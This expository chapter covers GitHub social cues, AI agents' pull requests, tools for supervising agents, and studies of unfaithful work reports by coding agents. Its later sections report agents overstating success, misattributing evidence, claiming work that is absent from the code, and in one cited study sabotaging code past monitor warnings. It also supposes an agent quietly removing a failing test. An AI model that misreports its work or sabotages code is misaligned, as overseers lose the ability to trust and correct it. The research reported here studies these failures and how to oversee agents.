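Each program has a repository, which holds its files and their history. A commit is a saved set of changes, with its author, date and a short message describing it. Anyone can "fork" a public repository, meaning make their own copy and change it. They can then open a pull request to ask the owners to merge their changes into the original. The owners can accept, reject, discuss or ignore the request. People report faults and ask for features in posts called issues.

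Users also have profiles that list their projects and recent activity. They can follow a person or watch a repository to get new activity in a personal feed, and they can "star" a repository to bookmark it. The numbers of followers and stars are public too.

Much of this information is feedthrough, since people learn from the changed code what others did. People also communicate intentionally through commit messages and pull request descriptions, knowing that strangers may read them.

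### From a visible cue to a decision

For *Social Coding in GitHub* (2012), Dabbish, Stuart and colleagues interviewed 24 users, 13 of whom had a project with more than 80 watchers. Each interviewee went through a recent session on the site and explained how they interpreted the information on screen.

| What people saw | What they inferred | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Many recent commits | The project is alive, or the person is committed to it | Gave a newcomer tasks, or permission to change the code directly |
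| A sequence of commits in someone's copy | What that person is trying to build | Offered suggestions and asked for the finished change |
| Many watchers or followers | The project is good, or the person is important | Looked more closely, and studied how the person wrote code |
| A commit to files they relied on | Their own program might break | Joined the discussion or fixed the problem themselves |

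One developer said that "commits tell a story" because they show the direction someone is taking. Another looked at a user's copy of his program and saw that the user was combining it with a development version of Rails, a web framework. Without being asked, he checked whether the two worked together. Developers also watched for new releases of the projects they used so that they could adapt their own code in time. One project owner said that engineers at a popular website watched his changes because a faulty release could lose them a day's work.

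The record saved people many questions about what others had done, but its cues worked less well when people needed to know each other's reasons or plans. Owners turned down changes that would conflict with their later plans, which contributors could not see. Sometimes an owner and a contributor went through several rounds of comments, as in ordinary grounding, before the owner understood what a change was for.

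The interviews are good evidence that people draw these inferences and act on them, but Dabbish and colleagues did not check how often the inferences were right.

### Judging a stranger

For *Impression Formation in Online Peer Production* (2013), Marlow, Dabbish and Herbsleb interviewed 18 project owners about people they didn't know. The owners made some judgments very quickly. One thought a developer was inexperienced for using a database that the owner considered badly designed, and another gave someone "geek cred" for knowing Pascal and Erlang. An empty profile suggested a beginner, or someone who had joined only to complain about bugs.

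The owners also described ten recent pull requests from strangers, five they had accepted and five they had declined. The accepted ones were mostly small and easy to check, so it hardly mattered who had sent them. With larger or riskier changes, owners also considered whether the person was worth helping. One owner saw that a contributor had no history on the site and so tried to be gentle, but he still didn't accept the code.

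In another case, an owner took the contributor for "kind of a junior level experience guy". The contributor, who happened to be another of the 18 interviewees, had been a professional programmer for over ten years and ran a popular project. His profile couldn't correct the owner's impression because the owner hadn't looked at it. In four of the ten cases, owners formed an opinion before looking at the profile or without looking at all, and in three of these they assumed that the stranger was a beginner. Ten cases are too few to say how common this is.

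### Which pull requests owners accept

*Influence of Social and Technical Factors for Evaluating Contribution in GitHub* (Tsay, Dabbish and Herbsleb, 2014) analysed 659,501 closed pull requests to 12,482 active projects, of which owners had accepted 72%. The table gives the effect of each factor on the odds of acceptance, which are the chance of acceptance divided by the chance of rejection. The last column converts this effect into a chance of acceptance for a pull request that would otherwise have a 72% chance. "More" means one standard deviation more on a logarithmic scale.

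| Factor | Odds multiplied by | New chance |
|---|---|---|
| The contributor follows the person who closes the request | 2.87 | 88% |
| The contributor has permission to change the code directly | 1.64 | 81% |
| More past activity in the project | 1.36 | 78% |
| More followers | 1.18 | 75% |
| The change includes tests | 1.17 | 75% |
| More lines changed | 0.74 | 65% |
| A more popular project (more stars) | 0.65 | 62% |
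| More comments on the request | 0.45 | 54% |

The first effect is a 187% increase in the odds of acceptance. Tsay and colleagues describe it as a 187% increase in acceptance, but a 72% chance can't almost triple, because it would exceed 100%.

Social connections were more strongly associated with acceptance than tests were, but this doesn't prove favouritism. People who follow an owner may know better what the project needs. Tsay and colleagues also collected follower data only once, at the end, so some people may have started following the owner after their code was accepted.

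A history of taking part in a project is hard to fake, whereas anyone can follow an owner with one click. That history seemed to matter when owners were unsure. Newcomers' contributions were usually rejected after a long discussion, but the length of the discussion made almost no difference for people with a lot of past activity in the project.

### When the record misleads

A profile shows only what someone has done in public on GitHub. Some projects in the 2012 study took changes through mailing lists instead, and companies can pay to keep their repositories private. An engineer with twenty years of private work can therefore have a profile as empty as a student's.

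People also prepare their activity for an audience. One developer said he kept his commit messages "snappy" and his code clean because so many people were watching, and compared it to being on stage with a "Hollywood smile". Another made changes less often for the same reason, so he might have been busy in a week when his record showed little activity. Some watched a friend's project to raise its standing. A tidy history is easier to follow, like the work of Schmidt's competent colleague, who discloses only what others need. But a tidy history also hides the failed attempts.

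Owners of popular projects also have too much to look at. One of Marlow and colleagues' interviewees said he didn't have the "mental capacity" to know everyone who contacted him, and looked people up only after they had appeared several times. Others chose what to read by what people were commenting on. Projects that appeared on outside news sites gained watchers, so a high watcher count can reflect good publicity.

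Silence on GitHub is as hard to interpret as it was for Cramton's students. One developer took a long list of unanswered pull requests as a sign that the owner neglected outsiders, but the owner might be ill or waiting for the contributors to fix something. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that requests stall both because owners don't respond and because contributors run out of time or lose interest. Similarly, if the clinic's programmer finds that nobody has changed a booking program for two years, the program may have been abandoned, or it may not have needed changes.

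### When an agent opens the pull request

AI agents now write commits, open pull requests and describe what they changed. Much of the research on this uses AIDev, a dataset that contains 932,791 pull requests by agents. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) reports that these were identified by bot accounts, labels and information stored with the commits. The dataset therefore misses code that someone generated with an agent but submitted under their own name without any of these markers. It first appeared in 2025, so it provides little evidence about today's strongest models.

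*A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) found that pull request acceptance rates varied a lot between agents, averaging 83% for OpenAI's Codex and 45% for GitHub's Copilot. People use these agents differently, so the rates are not a clean comparison of their code. With Copilot, a maintainer (someone who looks after a project) assigns an issue to the agent, which then opens a pull request. That pull request shows that a maintainer wanted the work done, but not that an outsider cared enough about the project to volunteer.

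*Merged, Not Measured* (2026) compared agents' and people's pull requests that tried to make programs faster in the same repositories. Someone other than the author approved 35% of the agents' requests and 53% of the people's. Projects merged nearly all the approved requests, 95% of the agents' and 96% of the people's. They also merged 61% of the people's unapproved requests, mostly because people merged their own, but only 12% of the agents'. Raw acceptance rates therefore partly reflect who has permission to merge. But when an agent had its own bot account, its acceptance rate also rose with its track record in the repository, somewhat as it did for human contributors in 2014.

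### Does the description match the code?

Readers usually start with a change's description to find out what the change is for. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong, Pinna and colleagues, 2026) compared descriptions with code in 23,247 agent pull requests from AIDev. The study's program scored whether a description's length suited the size of the change, whether the kinds of file it mentioned had changed, and whether its wording fitted the type of task. It flagged 406 requests (1.7%) as highly inconsistent.

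The true share is probably higher. In a hand-checked sample of 600, the program missed 45% of the clearly misleading descriptions, and about a quarter of the descriptions it flagged were false alarms. It also can't detect a description that names the right files but is wrong about what the new code does.

Gong and colleagues then classified 432 partly or wholly misleading descriptions by hand. The most common fault, at 45%, was claiming changes that weren't in the code. Another 22% left out significant changes, and 19% contained only generic or unfinished text. Gong and colleagues warn reviewers about empty changes and phrases like "I'm starting to work on it", so some of the changes missing from the code may be work that an agent announced but never did.

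Projects accepted 28% of the flagged requests and 80% of the others. Much of this gap comes from Copilot, which produced 234 of the 406 flagged requests and had only eight of them accepted. Without Copilot, the figures are about 62% and 82%. The remaining gap could exist because reviewers distrust bad descriptions, or because agents that describe their work badly also do it badly. The difference was still significant after Gong and colleagues controlled for factors including the agent and the size of the change.

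### Who wrote it, and who read it?

Readers of a GitHub pull request may now have to infer whether a person or an AI wrote it. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Raskin, 2026) covers pull requests that maintainers had called "AI slop", meaning low-quality generated work. Their number rose in mid-2025 and peaked in May 2026. Contributors had disclosed using AI in 14% of them. Maintainers' reasons for the label ranged from code that failed to build to "looks AI to me", so some of the accusations may be wrong. The 14% also excludes pull requests that no maintainer called slop, and people who submit careful work may disclose AI use more often.

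Comments used to show that other people were paying attention to a change, but many now come from software. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that, in repositories where both people and AI agents open pull requests, 58% of the reviewed agent pull requests and 53% of the reviewed human ones had reviews only from AI. About a quarter of people's comments on agents' pull requests were commands to an agent. A maintainer can also read a change without leaving any trace, so a missing review doesn't prove that nobody looked.

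*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covered at least 54,000 merged pull requests per quarter. Human reviewers' comments per thousand lines of code fell by roughly half from early 2024, both in work with signs of AI and in work without. This suggests reviewers are paying less attention, though the rate would also fall if they left the same number of comments on longer changes.

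### The firm that doubled its pull requests

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer set a target in June 2025 of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 by April 2026. By then, the company labelled about 90% of all pull requests as written by AI.

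The typical pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, even though a public target gives people a reason to split their work into smaller pieces. The additional pull requests were more often new features and bug fixes than routine maintenance. Developers worked about one more day a month, which explains at most a fifth of the increase. He and colleagues also compared each developer's output with that developer's earlier output and with coworkers' output in the same month. By this stricter estimate, AI use multiplied output by about 1.5. The exact effect is uncertain because developers chose when and how much to use AI.

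Reviewing did not keep up. The number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Projects didn't undo a larger share of changes, and follow-up fixes didn't suggest a sudden drop in quality. But these measures miss many defects, and they don't measure whether the new features were worth having. He and colleagues also warn that sorting pull requests by type relies on their titles, which AI tools write in a more uniform style than people do.

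### Does volume still signal commitment?

Signalling theory gives a reason to think that a large number of commits is less reliable evidence of someone's interest in a project when an agent makes them. A sign is reliable if it is hard to produce without the quality it stands for. A hundred commits used to take weeks of evenings, so few people made them for a project they didn't care about. If an agent can make them in an afternoon, they are much weaker evidence that the person who started the agent cares.

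The data support the first half of this argument, that output now takes less time. At He and colleagues' company, pull requests doubled while days of activity rose from about 14 to 15 a month, so each pull request represents roughly half as much working time as before. Average monthly spending on one of the AI tools rose from $42 to $856 per developer between July 2025 and April 2026, so a long list of pull requests may partly reflect how much someone used the tool.

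The second half of the claim, about commitment, is still untested. The people in these studies were paid employees with a target, and nobody doubted that they would stay. To test the claim on volunteers, researchers would have to check whether people who make many commits in their first month are still contributing a year later, and whether this is less true now than before agents were common. A committed maintainer may also use an agent to clear a backlog of bugs, in which case a burst of commits still signals commitment, as it did in 2012.

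A sequence of commits can still show what an agent changed and in what order, but the purpose of those changes may be in the instructions a person gave the agent, which readers often can't see. Agents affect follower and star counts less directly, since writing code doesn't automatically bring a project more of either.

Reviewers say they have already changed what they look for. Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 people with experience of code review, most of whom had reviewed at least ten AI-written pull requests. If a person had reorganised code that passed its automated tests and supposedly worked as before, 52% would probably accept it without further explanation, but only 20% would if an AI had done it. The real difference may be smaller, because the question about AI always came second and was worded slightly differently. Reviewers judged newcomers more by how they took part in the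 current review than by their profile alone. For AI-written code, 42% wanted evidence that a known person would maintain it, and one reviewer wrote, "I am reviewing the submitter's work, not the model's output."

The clinic's programmer could likewise read a few old issues in each booking program, rather than count commits, to see whether somebody understood the fault, explained the fix and came back when it failed. An agent could have drafted those replies too, but several years of them would still show that somebody kept the project going.

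Newcomers may find it harder to build up such a history. *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (2026) examined 294 widely used projects and, according to Rahman and colleagues, found that one-time contributors' merge rate fell 18% below what earlier trends predicted. According to *Open Source Stewardship Communities* (2026), GitHub began in 2026 to let projects turn off pull requests or restrict them to existing collaborators, and gave the rise of AI-assisted requests as one reason. Either setting saves maintainers a lot of reading, but newcomers can no longer show commitment by sending the project code.

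## Watching AI agents at work: a design canvas and parallel coding sessions

Reviewers on GitHub usually see an agent's work after the agent has finished. The person who gave it the task can watch it work and step in early, but people often start an agent so they can do something else.

### Why people look away

Agents can now do long tasks on their own. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, an organisation that tests AI models, report that public models complete tasks that take skilled people up to 27 hours, with a 50% success rate (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). Most of the tasks involve software.

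The 27 hours are how long the task would take a person, not how long the agent runs. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete successfully. At five times human speed, an agent would finish a 27-hour task in about 5.4 hours, so the clinic's programmer could start one in the evening and find it finished in the morning.

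She could also find that it had failed. A model that succeeds half the time overall may be much more reliable on some tasks than on others. METR found that GPT-5, a model from 2025, succeeded half the time on tasks of a little over two hours. In repeated attempts at tasks of about that length, the model always succeeded on roughly a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Watching would waste her time on some tasks and save her hours on others, but she may not know beforehand which kind she has.

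The 27-hour figure is also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026) calculates in a forum post, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, that plausible errors in the human completion times could make such figures 2.3 times too high or too low. Naam (2026) objects in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that agents handle much shorter tasks in real work at OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, extrapolations from METR's chart are 33 and 41 times the two companies' own figures. METR warns that its tasks are cleaner than real work, and compares an agent to a new hire or freelancer who lacks the background. An agent that can finish a 27-hour test task may still get a two-hour job wrong if nobody has told it what the clinic agreed on the telephone.

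Anyone who does watch an agent work has a lot to read. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites a report from Anthropic that a single request to its model Claude produces roughly 12 actions and 3,200 words. Reading those words takes about 13 minutes. The paper also cites measurements in which coding agents wrote six to nine times faster than adults read.

### An agent on the designer's canvas

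An agent's work is quicker to follow in a picture than in a log. In *When to Hand Off, When to Work Together*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) built an agent for Figma, a program in which designers arrange text, images and shapes on a shared canvas. The designer speaks to the agent and can click on an item while saying "make this larger". The agent works in visible steps, choosing from 38 operations such as drawing a rectangle. After each step it compares the canvas with its plan, and it stops after at most ten rounds. A small figure moves around the canvas to show where the agent is working, and short messages describe its progress.

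This gives the designer much of the information the workspace awareness framework lists, including the agent's location and the changes it is making. Ten professional designers used the agent to make one section of a web page and then a whole page, and all said they could anticipate its next steps. One explained, "I just see it creating a button, and I know what's happening." Another saw the style of the opening section taking shape and went to look for reference images for the next section. Some noticed from the agent's early steps that their instructions had been unclear.

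The designers also wanted to edit the canvas while the agent was working, but the agent could not distinguish their changes from its own. It compared the canvas before and after each step, so if a designer moved a heading in the meantime, the agent might treat the new position as an error and move the heading back. Designers who experienced this stopped touching the canvas during a run and saved their ideas for the interview afterwards.

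In the framework's terms, the agent had information about the objects but not about authorship. A human partner at the same table would have seen who moved the heading. The designers could see enough of the agent's work to know when to help, but they couldn't help safely until the agent also had information about them.

### Letting the agent see the designer

Son and colleagues therefore built a second version, called CLEO. It keeps separate records of its own changes and the user's, and checks what the user did while it was idle. It revises its plan only when the user's actions conflict with the plan or suggest a new direction. Users can stop it at any time, or call its name and give it another instruction while it works.

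Twelve other designers, averaging 4.2 years of professional experience, used CLEO for two tasks lasting 30 and 40 minutes. On a later day they watched recordings of themselves and explained what they had been doing. Son and colleagues divided the sessions into 255 turns, each covering everything the agent did in response to one request.

| What the designer did during the turn | Share of turns |
|---|---|
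| Watched the agent | 70.20% |
| Left it alone to do something else | 69.41% |
| Worked on the design at the same time | 33.73% |
| Gave it new instructions | 26.67% |
| Stopped it | 7.06% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because designers often did several of these things in one turn. In 30% of turns they handed over the task and never looked, and in 14% they only watched. Designers who didn't yet know what the agent could do tended to watch from start to finish, even when they saw something they wanted to change. Those with more pressing work of their own looked away, then came back after making some progress on that work.

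Designers worked at the same time as the agent in several ways. Some copied a finished piece and used it elsewhere while the agent kept working. Others duplicated an unfinished piece to try a different version, or completed a part of the job that the agent hadn't reached. Some changed one element to show the agent what they wanted, which was easier than describing the right spacing in words.

The designers intervened to correct mistakes, but also for other reasons. Poor quality prompted action in 15% of turns and a misunderstanding in 11%. In 15%, the designers wanted to see or use a result sooner, and in 4%, the half-finished design gave them a new idea. More capable agents should need fewer corrections, but people may still want to step in for the other two reasons.

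An edit can be ambiguous even when there is a record of who made it. A designer who changes the colour of one button may want the agent to change them all, or only want that one to be different. This is ordinary grounding, with a movement on the canvas as the evidence. Son and colleagues suggest that an agent could pause when the user's cursor approaches the item it is working on. They add that watching alone doesn't show that someone is about to intervene, since people also watch to learn. Four designers wanted a more explicit signal, such as dragging the agent's figure to another part of the canvas to tell it to work there.

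The 33.73% describes what designers did, not how often CLEO understood them. It also doesn't show how much the tracking helped, because nobody did the same tasks with the older version and CLEO had other new controls. The agent's pace mattered too. The first version used Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, and worked slowly enough for people to follow each step. If an agent finished a page almost instantly, the designer could only judge the result.

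### Three coding sessions and two monitors

While a designer can follow one agent on one canvas, programmers increasingly run several agents, each in its own window and working on its own task. In June 2026, Long and colleagues interviewed 14 researchers and developers at their own research organisation who regularly worked this way. On average, the interviewees estimated spending 45% of their coding time with several agent sessions at once, 49% with one, and 6% without AI. Three sessions at once was the most common arrangement.

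The developers had started running several sessions at once because they didn't like waiting for one. But they then spent the waiting time supervising the others. One developer, running five or six sessions, was "pretty much always answering questions from the machine".

Long and colleagues grouped what these people did to cope into five practices: planning, isolating, logging, observing and triaging.

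Developers planned by splitting the work into small tasks and giving each agent the files, limits and standards it needed. Many also picked one task to watch closely and left the others for later. Eleven of the 14 isolated the sessions by dividing the code so that no two agents would change the same files. One developer found that reconciling overlapping changes took longer than doing the tasks one after another.

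People made up for poor memory by keeping logs. One developer concentrated on one window for a while, then couldn't remember or find what they had told the agent in another. Seven people kept text files of decisions and results, which they could also give to the next session. People sometimes looked at these files instead of the work itself. One developer who read a lot of them said, "I'm not looking at code."

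To observe the agents, ten people arranged their windows to see every session at a glance, but the windows were too small to show detail. The others gave each agent a full screen and switched between screens. In both arrangements, people missed updates when they turned away.

Triaging meant deciding which agent needed attention. The developers checked whether an agent had finished, had a question, had hit an error or was taking unusually long. They most often missed questions and errors, the two that needed an immediate response. A silent agent could be working, finished or stuck, and developers would open a session to find that it had been waiting for an answer.

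### A planning view, a logger and a dashboard

ParallelPilot is a program that supports these practices alongside a developer's usual tools. Its planning view takes a list of tickets, which are short descriptions of tasks. A language model looks for tickets that change the same file or depend on each other's results, then proposes which agent should do what and in which order. Suppose the clinic's programmer wants to add page numbers to the list of bookings and a button to download the list. If both changes affect the same file, the planning view recommends making them one after the other. She can accept this plan or ask for a different one.

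Once the agents start, a logger stores each session at three lengths: the full record, a medium-length account of changes and decisions, and a brief summary. A dashboard shows a card for every task, sorted into "Done", "Running Now" and "Next". A card is blue while the agent works. When the agent needs attention, the card turns yellow, blinks and displays the agent's question, which the developer can answer by clicking through to the agent's own window. The card turns green when the agent reports that it has finished, and the developer is supposed to check the result before confirming it.

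The blinking card reverses the roles in Dabbish and Kraut's game, since the agent has the question and the developer is busy. The card lets her choose when to respond, which helps her concentrate. But like the players in McFarlane's experiment, she may leave some questions unanswered, and an agent waiting for an answer may do nothing for hours.

This also limits how long an agent can usefully work unattended. Long and colleagues illustrate the dashboard with an invented developer who sees a card start to blink as she gets up for a bathroom break. If she had already left for the night, an agent capable of working for 27 hours might have stopped after one minute, waiting for instructions on records it couldn't import. A developer can prevent some of these stops by answering the likely questions before she leaves.

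Alerts about questions may be easier to get right than warnings about bad work. Long and colleagues cite a study of more than 100 developers in which an agent sabotaged the code. 94% of the developers failed to detect the sabotage, and 56% accepted malicious code even when a monitor had explicitly warned them. Some said they "didn't dwell on" the alerts. A developer who ignores an agent's question will eventually notice that the task isn't finished, but if she ignores a warning, the work continues and seems fine.

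### More tickets, but no more control

In August 2026, 16 people from the same company tried ParallelPilot. All had run parallel sessions before, though 15 rated themselves as beginners or somewhat experienced. Each had 20 minutes to complete six tickets with ParallelPilot and another 20 minutes to complete six tickets in a different project without it. In both rounds they could run several sessions of GitHub's Copilot and use Copilot to help them plan.

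| Average result | Without ParallelPilot | With ParallelPilot |
|---|---|---|
| Tickets completed, out of six | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Most agents running at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Noticed when agents finished or needed help (1–7) | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| Mental effort of tracking the agents (1–7) | 4.63 | 2.75 |
| Felt in control (1–7) | 3.94 | 4.31 |
| Succeeded in redirecting an agent (1–7) | 3.94 | 4.13 |

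The first four differences were statistically significant, and the last two were not. Eight people finished all six tickets without ParallelPilot and 14 did with it, so the gain might have been larger if there had been more tickets. Fourteen of the 16 participants preferred ParallelPilot to their current way of working.

The experiment had only 16 participants, so it can't rule out a modest improvement in control. But the same people reported a much larger improvement in noticing what the agents needed. The dashboard shows that an agent has stopped, but not whether a busy agent is taking the right approach. When Long and colleagues asked which arrangement made the agents' output easier to verify, nine people saw no difference, four chose ParallelPilot and three chose the ordinary tools.

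Some people may even have understood the code less well with ParallelPilot. Two participants said that switching between sessions in their usual set-up made them work out what each agent was doing, which refreshed their memory. With ParallelPilot, they no longer had to do this. One described the change as "giving up my internal representation", and another was less inclined to ask follow-up questions or inspect the work closely. A developer who has lost track of the details will find it harder to redirect an agent, even if a blinking card alerts them promptly.

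It is unclear how much of the gain came from the dashboard. ParallelPilot also planned the work, and participants watched a five-minute video about the five practices before using it. Of the eight people who used ParallelPilot first, six applied what they had learned when they later worked without it, for instance by asking which tickets would change the same files. So some of the benefit probably came from good advice, which a team could follow without new software.

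The experiment was also much easier than an ordinary working day. Participants sat in front of the screens throughout, so they never had to catch up after a night away, and twenty minutes is too short to forget much. Nobody had to review or merge code, and Long and colleagues only lightly checked that the completed tickets matched real changes in the code. At the company He and colleagues studied, the number of pull requests grew much faster than the number of reviewers, so the extra ticket and a half might just have waited for review.

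### A second-hand view of the work

Other models wrote much of the account of the agents' work that people saw on the dashboard. GPT-5 mini, a small model chosen for its speed, summarized the logs, and a larger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, looked for signs that an agent needed help. The logs include the agent's own reports on its progress, which may be inaccurate.

A designer using Figma saw the button appear, while the clinic's programmer might see a card stating that an agent was adding tests to the booking program. Reading the card is closer to asking someone else what a colleague is doing than to glancing at the colleague's screen, even though it feels like a glance. If the agent had removed a test that kept failing, a poor summary could still describe this as work on the tests, and the card would look normal.

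A short summary is probably good enough for questions such as "has it stopped?", because the developer will soon find out if it is wrong. The summary is weaker evidence that the work is correct. ParallelPilot sensibly compensates by keeping the full records, linking each card to the agent's window, and prompting the developer to confirm that a task is finished. These safeguards help only if she uses them, and a reassuring summary gives her less reason to. Long and colleagues suggest showing more detail for risky changes, such as altering a database's structure, than for fixing a typo in code.

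### Reviewing the records later

When nobody watches an agent work, someone can read the records afterwards. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight university tutors for three months as they reviewed conversations between 159 students and an AI assistant that helped with statistics exercises. The assistant answered questions in a chat and did not carry out long tasks, but people who review agents' logs may well also have many records to read, most of them unremarkable, and little time.

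The students and the assistant had 2,493 interactions, and the tutors skipped most of them. Besides teaching and marking, each tutor had to comment on at least five conversations a week. At that minimum, they would have covered 480 conversations in twelve weeks. Even this became tedious, and one tutor eventually did not want "to read it anymore".

The tutors also had little power to change the assistant. The lecturer wanted to check the quality of their comments before letting them affect students, so the comments changed the assistant only once, in the ninth week, when it was instructed to keep its explanations short and give away less in its hints. For most of the term, tutors wrote comments without knowing whether they made any difference. A designer who corrected CLEO could see the agent's response on the canvas, but a tutor might find the same fault in the next week's conversations.

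At the same time as that revision, Faas and colleagues added five features to the tutors' software.

| Change | What the tutors made of it |
|---|---|
| A filter for choosing conversations, for example by length | Made the work less repetitive |
| A page for sharing conversations with other tutors | Created "a sense of community" |
| An inbox with comments on their feedback | Useful, but they wanted comments more often |
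| A way to save conversations for later | Little discussed, though one tutor used it to raise cases with colleagues |
| Messages to students | Allowed more targeted help, but students couldn't reply |
| The revision of the assistant | Made the purpose of reviewing clearer, but its effects remained hard to see |

The filter let tutors choose the conversations they found most stimulating, which is a reasonable way to make a dull job bearable but could leave some conversations unchecked. If every tutor avoids short, boring conversations, nobody will find a wrong formula in one. Mixing the tutors' own choices with a random selection would reduce this risk.

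The tutors lacked common ground on what counted as a good answer from the assistant, which a shared page could reveal but not resolve. One tutor noticed that he or she had treated something as a problem in one conversation and taken the opposite view in another. Tutors asked for guidance so that they would all be "on the same page". Faas and colleagues argue that somebody, such as the teaching team, has to decide what the assistant should do and take responsibility for that decision.

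The findings are tentative because the study covered only eight tutors and about three weeks with the new software. In the questionnaires, all but one tutor felt more competent at reviewing after the changes. All but one also rated the work as no more sociable than before, or less so, which doesn't entirely match the talk of community in the discussions. The study was about how the job felt, so it can't show whether the changes helped tutors catch more of the assistant's mistakes.

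The tutors suggested grouping similar conversations so they could comment on a whole group at once. Faas and colleagues also consider having reviewers read a summary of each group, which would let them cover far more conversations with less repetition. But reviewers who relied on the summary would miss any mistake it left out.

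## Reports that coding agents write about their own work

One evening the clinic's programmer asks an agent to stop the booking program from letting two patients reserve the same treatment room at the same time. She goes home and doesn't monitor its work. By morning the agent has left her a message saying that it has found the cause, fixed it, passed all the tests and put the new version online. She has to decide before the clinic opens at nine whether the staff can rely on the program.

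A work report is a message in which an agent gives its own account of what it has done and established so far in a task. Unlike a meeting recap, which describes what other people did, a work report is written by the agent that did the work.

### What she has to go on

Besides the report, the programmer has the changed files, the test results and a log of the commands the agent ran. These reach her in the three ways Gutwin and Greenberg described for people sharing a workspace.

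| What she has | How it informs her | What she can learn | What she still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed files | Feedthrough | What is different now | Whether the change works |
| Test results | Feedthrough | How the program behaved in the situations tested | How it behaves in any other situation |
| Command log | Consequential communication, recorded | What the agent did, in what order, and what came back | Which of the many lines matter |
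| Report | Intentional communication | What the agent presents as finished, and why | Whether that is true |

The log fits the scheme a little loosely, because nobody was watching when the agent ran the commands. Agents also write commit messages, which are small reports. Of the four items in the table, only the report is written for the reader, so it is the quickest to read and the only one that directly answers her question. It may also give reasons, which would be hard for her to work out from the files.

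The other three also depend partly on the agent, since it often chooses which tests to run and how much of their output to keep. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that ran Biome, a program that looks for faults in code, and filtered the output down to a single line stating that Biome had checked 236 files and applied no fixes. The agent reported "All clean." The line showed only that the check had run, and a later check found a formatting error.

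### "Done" and "deployed and healthy"

Yang and colleagues studied conversations from SWE-chat, a collection of coding-agent sessions that developers recorded and agreed to make public. They started with cases in which a user challenged a claim in an agent's report and the agent then admitted the error or corrected it. They compared each disputed claim with the records of the agent's work, and they call a claim unfaithful if the records contradict it or don't support it. The term doesn't describe the agent's motives, and most of the agents in their examples had done real work.

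In one case, a user wanted changes added to an existing pull request. The agent merged the changes, passed 225 tests, pushed a branch and reported "Done." But it had pushed to a new branch in the main repository, and the pull request was from a branch in a contributor's fork, so the push didn't update the pull request.

The user asked about the conflicts that the pull request still showed. The agent pushed again under the branch name it expected, but the pull request didn't change. Eventually the agent found that it had been using the wrong repository, so it connected to the fork and pushed the merged changes there. This time it checked that the pull request pointed to the right commit and was ready to merge.

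A reviewer could have read every changed line and rerun all 225 tests without finding anything wrong. The log showed a successful push, and only someone who knew where changes to the pull request should go would have noticed that the destination was wrong. The quickest way to find the fault was to open the pull request, as the user did.

In another case, an agent pushed a fix and reported that production, the version real users depend on, was "deployed and healthy". The records contained a healthy result, but it was for an older commit. Later checks showed that the old process was still running and the new build had not yet started. A careful reader of the log could have caught the error by comparing two commit identifiers, which are long strings of letters and digits, but most people would probably stop at the word "healthy".

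### Four kinds of unfaithful claim

Yang and colleagues sorted 339 disputed claims into four categories. Some claims belong to more than one, so the shares add up to slightly more than 100%.

| Category | Claims | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 235 | 69.3% | "All changes are in place", when the page's own add and edit fields had not changed |
| Misreported observations | 45 | 13.3% | A to-do list that supposedly grew from 6 items to 14, when it had 10 |
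| Faulty technical explanations | 42 | 12.4% | Silence in an audio program blamed on one component that nobody had tested separately |
| Misattributed evidence | 28 | 8.3% | A fix "already on that PR", when the pull request had merged over an hour before the fix existed |

The "Done" report overstated its success, while the "deployed and healthy" report attributed a real result to the wrong version.

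Agents overstate success in several ways. In 110 claims, the agent presented something as complete or correct when a required part was missing or wrong. In 71, the program failed under a condition the agent had said it would handle. One agent raised a service's default limit from 100 search results to 20,000, then told the user to search again to see every serious finding. The web page still requested 100 results each time, so the new default never applied.

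In another 56 claims, the agent treated a step it had actually completed as proof of a larger result. One agent tested a rebuilt plugin with a stand-in for the program it was meant to run in. The plugin started in 19 milliseconds, and the agent told the user it would start without hanging, but it hung on the user's next attempt. Another agent added commands to create missing database tables and reported that the tables would now exist. Its own routine discarded these commands because each began with a comment.

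These proportions describe the claims that users noticed and agents admitted. A user soon finds out that a plugin hangs but may never learn that an explanation was wrong, so faulty explanations are probably more common than the table suggests. An agent might also admit to a mistake it hadn't made, to agree with the user. Yang and colleagues checked the records to guard against this, and left out 56 claims that they couldn't settle this way.

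### How common are they?

Yang and colleagues drew a separate random sample of SWE-chat sessions and took one report from each to find out how often reports contain unfaithful claims, whether or not anyone objects. One researcher compared the claims in 435 reports with the records, and another verified the judgments. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37.24%). Of these, 62 had one, 43 had two and 57 had three or more.

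The figure gives equal weight to a wrong number of to-do items and a fix that never reached its users, so it doesn't measure how many of these reports would have led to a bad decision. It may also be too low, because the researchers could not determine whether some claims were true. Yang and colleagues present the figure as a description of their sample, not an estimate for all coding agents. The developers in SWE-chat are early adopters who work in public and agreed to have their sessions recorded.

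The share is far higher than the 1.7% of pull request descriptions that Gong and colleagues' program flagged, but its rough checks would have let "Done" through.

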